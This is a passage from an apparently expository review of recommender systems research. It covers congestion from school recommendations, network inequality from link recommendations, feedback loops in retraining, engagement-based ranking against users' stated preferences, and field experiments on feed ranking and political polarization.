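They then ran a randomized trial in autumn 2025, with 15 programmes and cautious caps. They emailed recommendations to the families of 444 students and compared these students with 822 others. In the emailed group, 16.4% of students ranked a recommended programme. In the control group, 10.5% ranked one that the system would have recommended to them. In the emailed group, 5.6% got a place in such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

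No recommended programme rejected a student in the first group, but only 25 of those students got far enough down their rankings for a rejection to be possible. The trial is good evidence that recommendations change where students apply. It doesn't show that caps would prevent congestion on a larger scale, because it was too small to overcrowd a programme and had no group with uncapped recommendations. When the researchers recalculated the caps with 2025–26 applications, the caps for 4 of the 15 programmes fell to zero, so caps based on one year's data can be far too high for the next.

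Even perfect caps can't increase the number of places. In a simulation where every student followed a recommendation, the 15 programmes could take 873 of the 4,982 eligible students while still accepting at least 95% of applicants with High chances. Some of the 873 would displace students with lower chances, which the method allows.

There is also field evidence that congestion grows with scale. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which Altmann and colleagues gave job-seekers online advice about where to search, and the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. They also cite Neilson's report that information and recommendation tools caused congestion in Chile's school choice system.

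### How recommended connections change a network

Social platforms recommend people as well as posts, often through friend-of-friend recommendation. If Dana knows Eli and Eli knows Farah, the platform suggests Farah to Dana. This is sensible because people often meet through someone they both know. But each accepted recommendation changes what other people see. Once Dana accepts, Farah is a friend of a friend to everyone else Dana knows, so the platform may start suggesting her to them too.

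Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated this process in a network that starts with 100 members and keeps growing. Newcomers connect with some strangers and then with friends of their new friends. For a limited period, members also receive friend-of-friend recommendations and accept each one with a probability of 50%. The researchers compared this network with one that grew without recommendations, which no real platform can do.

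They measured inequality in the number of connections with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if a few people have nearly all of them. Friend-of-friend recommendations lowered the coefficient while they were running. After the recommendations stopped, it rose sharply and ended up higher than in the network without recommendations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to when people joined. Members present during the recommendations had built up many connections, while those who arrived later had few. As more newcomers joined, the well-connected members became a small, privileged minority. The size of the reversal depends on an assumption about how many contacts people keep, since the delayed effect was weaker when the model had people drop an old connection whenever they accepted a new one.

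The recommendations also had indirect effects, because newcomers found friends through connections the recommendations had created. In a simulated A/B test that gave recommendations to half the members, the researchers underestimated how unequal the network would be if everyone received them, even after correcting for interference.

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Espín-Noboa and colleagues, 2022) compares five algorithms on artificial networks of 1,000 people, 30% of whom belonged to a minority group. In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the person the algorithm ranked first and dropped a random existing link. The researchers defined the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of people by PageRank, which scores people by who links to them and how important those people are.

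Four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's, although none of them used information about group membership. The same four also made popular people more popular. The fifth, Node2Vec, represents each person as a point in space and recommends people whose points are close together. It had smaller and more balanced effects on visibility and reduced inequality in follower counts.

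The results also depended on whom people preferred to follow. Three of the algorithms, including friend-of-friend, harmed the minority's visibility most when both groups tended to follow people from the other group. They had little effect when only one group preferred its own members. The minority's visibility sometimes fell even as links within the minority increased. Ferrara and colleagues note that they had not validated these results with real data.

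Friend-of-friend recommendation increased inequality from the start in one simulation and at first reduced it in the other. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues chose a friend of a friend at random, while Ferrara and colleagues chose the person with the most paths through mutual contacts, who is likely to be popular already. A platform could describe either method as friend-of-friend recommendation, so no one can tell from the name alone which effect to expect.

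New connections can also change opinions. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, model both processes together. For a given person, the probability that the recommender selects a particular new contact is:

probability = ρ × opinion similarity + (1 − ρ) × structural similarity

Structural similarity depends on how many contacts the two people share. Each of the two similarities is scaled to add up to 1 over all possible new contacts, and ρ sets the balance between them. Each person accepts the recommended contact and drops an old one at random. Then everyone's opinion shifts in response to their contacts' opinions.

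Relying strongly on either kind of similarity produced polarization, here meaning a wide spread of opinions on one issue rather than dislike of the other side. With opinion similarity, the network split into two camps of about equal size. With structural similarity, it broke into one large group and many small ones, and most people ended up on the same side. Combining the two gave the mildest disagreement. The network stayed connected and opinions were more moderate when the recommender relied strongly on opinion similarity but also gave some weight to shared contacts, without favouring people with many shared contacts too heavily.

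Dantas Franco and colleagues chose settings under which everyone would eventually agree if connections stayed fixed or changed at random, so any polarization in the model must come from the way people change their connections. This makes the mechanism easy to study, but the model can't show how much of the polarization in a real country comes from recommenders.

### Weak ties and jobs on LinkedIn

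LinkedIn has tested how recommended connections affect real people. Its "People You May Know" feature combines predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and whether the two will interact afterwards. The number of mutual connections is one of its most important inputs. A recommender that predicts these things well will probably favour people who already share a social circle.

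Such people may be less useful for finding work. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that people learn more about jobs from "weak ties", such as acquaintances, because close friends mostly know the same things. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used experiments from 2015 and 2019 to test this. LinkedIn had randomly given more than 20 million members different versions of the feature, some of which led people to form more weak ties than others.

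The researchers looked for cases where a member joined a company at least a year after one of their connections had worked there, and at least a year after the two had connected. In an ordinary comparison, stronger ties were associated with more of these job moves. But sociable or capable people may have both more strong ties and better job prospects. When the researchers used only the differences in connections that the experiments had caused, the probability of a job move instead rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. When they measured tie strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties led to the most job moves.

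These findings on jobs come from the 2015 experiment, which covered over 4 million members and 19 million new connections. The 2019 experiment was larger but too recent for the researchers to follow longer-term job moves. It showed that new weak ties led members to apply for more jobs.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people received the recommendations and changed jobs. It suggests that the connections a platform can predict most easily are not always the ones that help people most at work. However, the measure doesn't show that the connection helped the person get the job, and the results don't show whether total employment rose. Rajkumar and colleagues checked for several forms of interference, such as changes in the number of invitations members received, but not for competition for the jobs themselves. The experiments also leave open whether networks became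 more unequal, so they neither confirm nor refute the simulations.

### Retraining on choices that the recommender influenced

Suppose two songs are equally good, but one has 51 plays and the other 49. A recommender shows the first song to the next 100 listeners, who all play it. The count is now 151 to 49, which favors the first song even more. In a test on the new plays, all of the recommender's predictions would be correct.

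*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an influential early simulation of this feedback loop. In each round, 100 simulated users each picked an item based on what they knew of its value to them and how high it was on their list. In one version the recommender learned from the data once, while in another it retrained after every round on choices that its own lists had influenced.

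Retraining made users' choices more alike but no better for them. Some similarity is harmless, because people with the same tastes should choose the same things. The researchers allowed for this by including an ideal recommender that knew exactly what each user would value. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a software tool for such simulations, explains that the feedback loop made behaviour more uniform than ideal recommendations would have. The losses were also unequal, and users who got less value from their choices tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's.

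*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) describes a more recent simulation that started from real data. It tested eight recommenders and a simple list of the most popular items on four datasets of films, music and shopping. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and usually gave it a high rating. The recommenders were then retrained on the enlarged dataset.

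The methods with the best long-run nDCG recommended relatively few different items, and several accurate methods recommended a narrower range over time. Popular items also gained more exposure than the growth of the data could explain. In the shopping dataset, choosing items at random would have added about one interaction per item in each round, but the average popularity of the recommended items grew much faster.

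Holzleitner and colleagues also tried two ways of reordering the lists. One gave more places to less popular items, and the other matched each list to the mix of popular and niche items that the user had chosen before. In the larger film dataset, both reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only when they were given a high weight relative to accuracy. They sometimes had little effect in the shopping dataset, where each user had rated a smaller share of the items.

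The simulated users could choose only from their recommendations, so an item the system left out could never gain an interaction. Real users also find items through search engines and friends, which probably weakens the feedback loop. Chaney and colleagues partly allowed for this by mixing new items into the lists.

The nDCG scores in the newer simulation have another problem. After each round, the researchers split the enlarged dataset at random into training and test data, so later tests included choices users had made from the recommender's own lists. A rise in nDCG could mean that the recommender predicted users' preferences better, or that it had narrowed what they chose.

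### What people learn to post

In the feedback simulations, the recommender did not affect which items people produced. On a real platform, people who post can see which of their messages spread, and may write more like them. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking by engagement gradually changes the messages available to everyone. This could happen even if a ranked feed has little immediate effect on any one reader's beliefs. On this view, experiments that find small effects on readers' opinions don't rule out serious harm to the supply of information.

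By this argument, experiments that give readers different feeds miss part of the effect of ranking, because both groups read posts from the same people. Suppose that 10% of posts are angry before a platform starts ranking by engagement. The new ranking shows angry posts at twice the rate people write them, while a chronological feed shows them at the rate they are written. Once people learn that anger gets attention, angry posts rise to 15% of what people write.

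An experiment at that point would find that angry posts make up 30% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the platform had never ranked by engagement, angry posts would have made up only 10% of what readers saw, so the full effect is 20 points. The experiment misses a quarter of this effect because ranking has also changed what people write, and both groups see those posts.

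These numbers are invented, and Clementson's article is a commentary, so neither shows how large the effect is on any real platform. To measure it, researchers could change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, and track what those members write.

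## Does ranking by predicted engagement give people what they say they want?

Large social platforms order posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. They rarely publish offline scores, so outsiders can't check whether a feed with higher recall suits its users better. The evidence below therefore concerns the goal these feeds share with most offline tests, predicting what a person will do. Researchers examine this goal by asking people what they want to see and comparing their answers with what the feed selects. These answers are people's stated preferences, while their revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want.

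Ranking by predicted engagement differs most clearly from what people say they want when the content is political. In an audit of Twitter, users rated tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall than those in a chronological feed, but they rated the political tweets in the engagement-based feed lower.

A typical feed predicts several kinds of behaviour for each post and adds them up with different weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give the formula that leaked documents attributed to TikTok:

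score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected viewing time + w₄ × P(play)

Here P is the predicted probability that the user takes each action. Employees usually choose the weights, based on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its internal research found that the high weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content.

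### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform that cared only about its users' welfare could still harm them by maximizing engagement, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows with a model of a person who has two selves. The platform sees only what people consume, so it faces the same inversion problem as the smart pantry that keeps ordering Doritos.

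In the model, a user reads posts one at a time. Each post costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. As long as the reflective self is interested, a post is also worth v on average. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. Each post is tempting with probability p. On average:

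posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted to read, and the second covers the extra posts they read because they couldn't stop. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The table compares four versions of a feed.

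| Feed | q | p | Posts read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise consumption from 5 posts to 8, but one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two feeds apart. If it keeps making the original feed harder to put down, sessions grow to 10 posts, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes the user quit. The platform's data would show sessions getting steadily longer until one of its most active users suddenly left.

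In this model, maximizing engagement works well if no content is very hard to put down and all content is about equally valuable. If more tempting posts are also more valuable, welfare rises with engagement up to a point and then falls. But engagement can be misleading even when people don't act on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos takes up more time than one short video that would have solved the problem.

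The model can't show which of these cases describes a real platform, and it assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the one that counts. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users after their sessions and check whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction.

### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 806 American Twitter users, conducted in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including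 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
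| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger was already common in the chronological timeline, where 52% of political tweets expressed it. Engagement-based ranking raised that share to 62%. It also raised the share of political tweets that expressed hostility towards the other side from 38% to 46%.

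Twitter's own experiments found that people stay on the site longer with the engagement-based timeline. By that measure they preferred it, but when asked, they were less keen on the political tweets it showed them. Milli and colleagues infer that the ranking doesn't simply give people what they would choose on reflection. The two preferences differ much less for tweets in general, where people slightly favored the ranked tweets when asked.

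Participants gave their opinion of the other side straight after reading each tweet, so these results don't show a lasting change in attitudes. They also had to consider all 20 or so tweets, whereas people normally scroll past many tweets.

The sample and the timing also limit the findings. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data and report that 76.7% of participants leaned left. The tweets were collected a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, when the platform was changing quickly. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 and the engagement-based timelines of 179. Some of what the audit measured may have been specific to that period, although Efstratiou and colleagues also found that accounts posting more agitating material gained visibility.

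A chronological feed is only one possible baseline, and it isn't a neutral one. It gives more space to people who post often, and users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the algorithm. It also includes any tweets that people wrote to suit the ranking, which hides part of the ranking's effect. The audit therefore shows how engagement-based ranking differed from one simple alternative at one time, but not that people want a chronological feed.

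### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Engagement combines behaviours that can mean different things. Someone who reposts an article usually wants others to read it, while someone who replies to a politician may be furious. Milli, Pierson and Garg call a behaviour "value-faithful" to the extent that people do it more with items they would value on reflection than with items they would value less. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on many things that turn out to be worthless.

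*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's values with several kinds of engagement on X, formerly Twitter. The study surveyed 715 American users about how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and humility, and used quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from their "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

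The researchers examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed, and compared the values in those posts with each user's own ranking of values. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well.

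The evidence of misalignment is much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation by recording what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in the posts participants engaged with matched their own values.

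| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but they can have a large influence on the ranking. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a thoughtful post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, the chances are 2% and 3%. With those weights, the scores are:

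thoughtful post = 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37

infuriating post = 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83

The infuriating post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the other one. If the user then replies angrily, the algorithm has one more example of a successful recommendation. An offline test that counts every interaction as a hit would have the same flaw, since it would score an angry reply to a held-out post the same as a like.

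The study supports this explanation but does not prove it. The engagement data contain 961 labelled events from 149 people, so a 6.8% share would be only about 65 replies. The researchers also did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies. Epstein and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility that future work must test.

Likes and reposts in the study matched people's values fairly well. The problem appears to lie in replies and in how heavily the ranking counts them. Some accounts of the study make broader claims than its figures support. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), for example, reports that people engage more readily with posts they disagree with than with posts that appeal to them.

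Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given some support for this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He added that X had recently given much more weight to predicted replies when the post comes from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X published no data with the statement. If Bier is right, the 2024 results identified a real fault but no longer describe the current feed.

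People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about the environment may want to read what its opponents are planning, and someone who ranks humility highly may still enjoy boastful footballers. Epstein and colleagues measured which values a post expressed, while people in the Twitter audit said whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. The audit's measure is closer to what a recommender has to decide. Although the two studies used different methods in different years, both found a gap between what the ranking promoted and what people said mattered to them.

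A platform can respond by changing its weights. In the model of Milli, Pierson and Garg, the best weight for users is proportional to:

value-faithfulness of the behaviour / variance of its prediction

Variance matters because a rare behaviour can be a good sign of value and still be hard to predict. The researchers applied this rule to six Facebook reactions and re-ranked links that people had shared in 2017. The top-ranked links included less misinformation and came from better sources than those ranked highest by Facebook's own weights. However, the researchers used the "love" reaction as their measure of value, and they did not show the new rankings to any users.

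### Ranking by what people say they want

A recommender can instead learn to predict stated preferences. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one set of models to predict each answer from the person's responses to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random.

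For 2,504 participants, the two kinds of model would have recommended different articles. The table compares results for this group, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt that reading it made them better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

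Someone choosing by engagement would have picked the first system. People also enjoyed its articles more, so it was giving them something they wanted. But the second system left them feeling better off, and they were willing to pay about 19% more for it. Both systems beat random recommendations on every measure, which suggests that predicting what people feel like reading is much better than making no prediction.

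The models for ideal preferences also used ordinary reactions to articles as input, but they learned to predict a different answer. A platform that surveyed enough users could therefore keep its behavioural data and change what its models predict. However, the experiment covered only one article per person, and its measures of benefit were also self-reported. Somebody who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may say that such an article made them better off whether or not it did.

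Milli and colleagues took the 20 or so tweets that each participant in their audit had rated and built a new timeline from the 10 that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the political sides than the engagement-based timeline.

The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The engagement-based ranking had shown people slightly more from their opponents than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). Giving people the political tweets they ask for could therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which they mostly see views they already hold.

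This result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Many tweets also had the same rating, so the researchers could break ties by putting less hostile tweets first. When they did, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. As with an offline test, nobody used either timeline, so the exercise can't show how people would have responded over time.

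### How reliable are stated preferences?

People may say they want serious news because it makes them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants prioritized accuracy and diversity, but also included entertaining posts that suited the person. They found these feeds more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. This is weak evidence that the feeds were better, because participants were judging their own work. The study also excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed, so it can't show how common the gap is.

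The answer also depends on how researchers ask people what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of asking what people wanted from a feed. When the information came from an interview, 48% of participants preferred the resulting feed to the baseline and 29% preferred the baseline. With a structured form, the figures were 33% and 28%, and the difference was not significant. If people dislike a feed built from their stated preferences, those preferences may be a poor target, or the questions may not have captured them.

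Asking people about their general values avoids having to survey them about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people re-rank their feeds by values they chose, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein, who worked on both that project and the study of X, told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", but speculated that many people want to see diverse posts.

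Platforms already use some survey data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop with industry experts, where several platforms said that predicted answers to questions about individual posts correlated with whether users kept coming back. The correlation depended on the question's wording and on how the platform measured retention, and the report identified no clear public evidence for it. Survey answers are also scarce compared with clicks and therefore harder to predict, so engagement still dominates most rankings.

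Even a perfect measure of what each reader wants would not show whether a feed is good for society. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that the timeline built from people's own ratings was less hostile than the engagement-based one, but the two did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' opinions of either political side.

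## What do experiments find when the outcome measured is social?

Audits of existing feeds, such as the one by Milli and colleagues, show what a ranking promotes and how people immediately react to it. To test whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to give different feeds to randomly chosen groups and survey them afterwards. Several teams have done this on real platforms, mostly around American elections. The outcome they report most often is affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and the other side.

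Most of the changes that experiments have tested had no detectable effect on the social outcome measured. In two experiments, researchers used language models to find particular kinds of post and move them in the ranking, and people's feelings toward the opposing political party shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. The rankers in these experiments order posts by scores such as respectfulness or toxicity. Such a score is a proxy for a social outcome, as recall would be, and with either measure researchers need to check whether raising it improves the outcome.

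### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. In three experiments published in 2023, they separately replaced the engagement-based feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, and showed people less from like-minded sources. In a fourth, published in 2025, they removed political adverts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) summarize the findings as "robust null effects" on political attitudes, including polarization.

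*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chronological feed substantially altered the political content in people's feeds and that people used the platforms less. In the reshare experiment, reshares spread political news, but removing them didn't detectably change people's opinions. Exposure and engagement can therefore change without a detectable change in the social outcome.

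The study compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal feed for only part of its duration. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore had an algorithm that spread less misinformation than usual. This criticism concerns misinformation, so it doesn't overturn the null results on polarization.

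Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when 4,965 users agreed to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The opinions of people who switched in the other direction did not change significantly.

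Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while users who switched it off kept following the same accounts. The Meta users who received a chronological feed in 2020 may likewise have had friends and pages that the algorithm had helped them find. Their results show the effect of removing the algorithm at that point, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.

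The result for switching the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people. They had all chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, so they may respond to an algorithm differently from other users. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed affective polarization or party loyalty, so a study that measured only those outcomes would have missed the change in opinions.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

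A chronological feed changes almost everything people see, so its effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied exposure to only one kind of content. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen, so the study did not need X's cooperation.

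A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as harmful if it had at least four of them. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

Participants used their normal feeds for three days, then had seven days of treatment in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, the extension moved the harmful posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted about 11 extra harmful posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, and the table shows the differences from those groups on scales from 0 to 100.

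| Outcome | Fewer harmful posts | More harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, so the changes in anger and sadness were probably brief. The margins of error for warmth are wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.1-point rise. But warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as it should have if the posts were the cause, which makes the finding more convincing than either result alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so few probably adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

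The drop in exposure was four times as large as the increase, but the two effects on warmth were about the same size. The number of harmful posts a platform removed would therefore have been a poor guide to how much attitudes would change.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in November 2025, reports the shift as two points in each direction, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The 2024 version reported no significant effect on engagement. But according to ScienceBlog's account of the later results, people who saw fewer harmful posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw.

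### Bridging-based ranking

Instead of removing hostile posts, a platform can promote posts that appeal to both sides. This is called bridging-based ranking. In its simplest form, the ranker estimates how much each group approves of a post and uses the lower figure:

bridging score = the lower of (approval among Democrats, approval among Republicans)

Suppose that a platform has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and must choose between two posts.

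| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on a Republican senator | 60% | 2% | 31% | 2% |
| News of a flood-relief plan | 24% | 20% | 22% | 20% |

A ranker that maximizes likes puts the attack first, while a bridging ranker puts the flood-relief plan first. X uses bridging to decide which user-written corrections to display under posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

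Some systems called "bridging" score the wording of a post for qualities such as compassion or curiosity instead of measuring approval, on the theory that opponents find it easier to listen to people who write this way. Both this approach and the approval-based one rest on the assumption that seeing such posts makes people feel better about the other side.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested that assumption in the largest experiment of this kind. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, used three entries chosen by a panel of judges, and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people in the United States. A browser extension applied one algorithm to each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except in the control group, which kept the platforms' usual feeds.

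The organizers' two rankers reorder posts and comments without adding or removing any. Uprank Bridging uses software from Google's Jigsaw unit to score each item for reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity (a sense of shared interests). It ranks items by the average of the six scores. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts with the same average and subtracts two penalties:

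score = constructive average − ½ × divisive average − ½ × toxic average

The divisive average covers fearmongering, stereotyping and related qualities such as moral outrage. The toxic average covers insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and general toxicity. A moving personal story that ends by blaming immigrants might have bridging, divisive and toxic averages of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. Uprank Bridging would score it 0.50, and the version with penalties would score it 0. A polite question with averages of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 would score 0.30 under Uprank Bridging and 0.25 under the version with penalties, so the two rankers would put these posts in opposite orders.

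Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues. A language model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging each candidate post would be to an average Democrat and an average Republican. A candidate post needs a score of at least 3 for both, and the ranker favours posts whose lower score is highest.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat, or figures showing that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also selects posts the user would probably disagree with from sources the user usually agrees with, and the reverse.

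Add News leaves existing posts in place and inserts stories from 95 news outlets with good reliability ratings. Half of the selection comes from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right. The ranker matches stories to topics the person has already seen, and the inserted stories make up at most 15% of the feed.

### What changed after up to six months

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. One was engagement, which they measured mainly by active time on each platform. They later merged two others, meaningful connections and experiences on the platforms, because the questions for both came from a single survey instrument. The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, of all five rankers on the outcomes from the main surveys. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

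| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027* |
| Good connections and experiences on the platforms | −0.038* |
| Empathy with the other side | +0.012 |
| Well-being | −0.003 |
| Support for violence by one's own side | +0.020 |
| Belief that the other side supports violence | +0.018 |
| Knowledge of recent political news | −0.024 |

The remaining outcome, negative emotions, was measured only in short surveys inside the feed. These surveys showed no significant effects on anything they measured, possibly because few people answered them. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

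The polarization index combines two kinds of question. People rated their warmth towards each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The average thermometer gap between the two parties was about 40 degrees, and the rankers reduced it by 1.5 degrees. That reduction was significant only at the 10% level, but the fall in the whole index was significant at the usual 5% level.

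Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings towards the other party, while the longer experiment by Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Part of the reduction in that gap came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which may be a less welcome way to reduce polarization. Neither the cooling towards their own party nor the warming towards the other was significant by itself.

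The fall in polarization could also be a false positive, because ten outcomes were tested. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The fall wouldn't pass a strict correction for ten tests. A real effect is more plausible, though, because polarization was the outcome that most of the rankers were meant to improve, and all five moved it in the intended direction.

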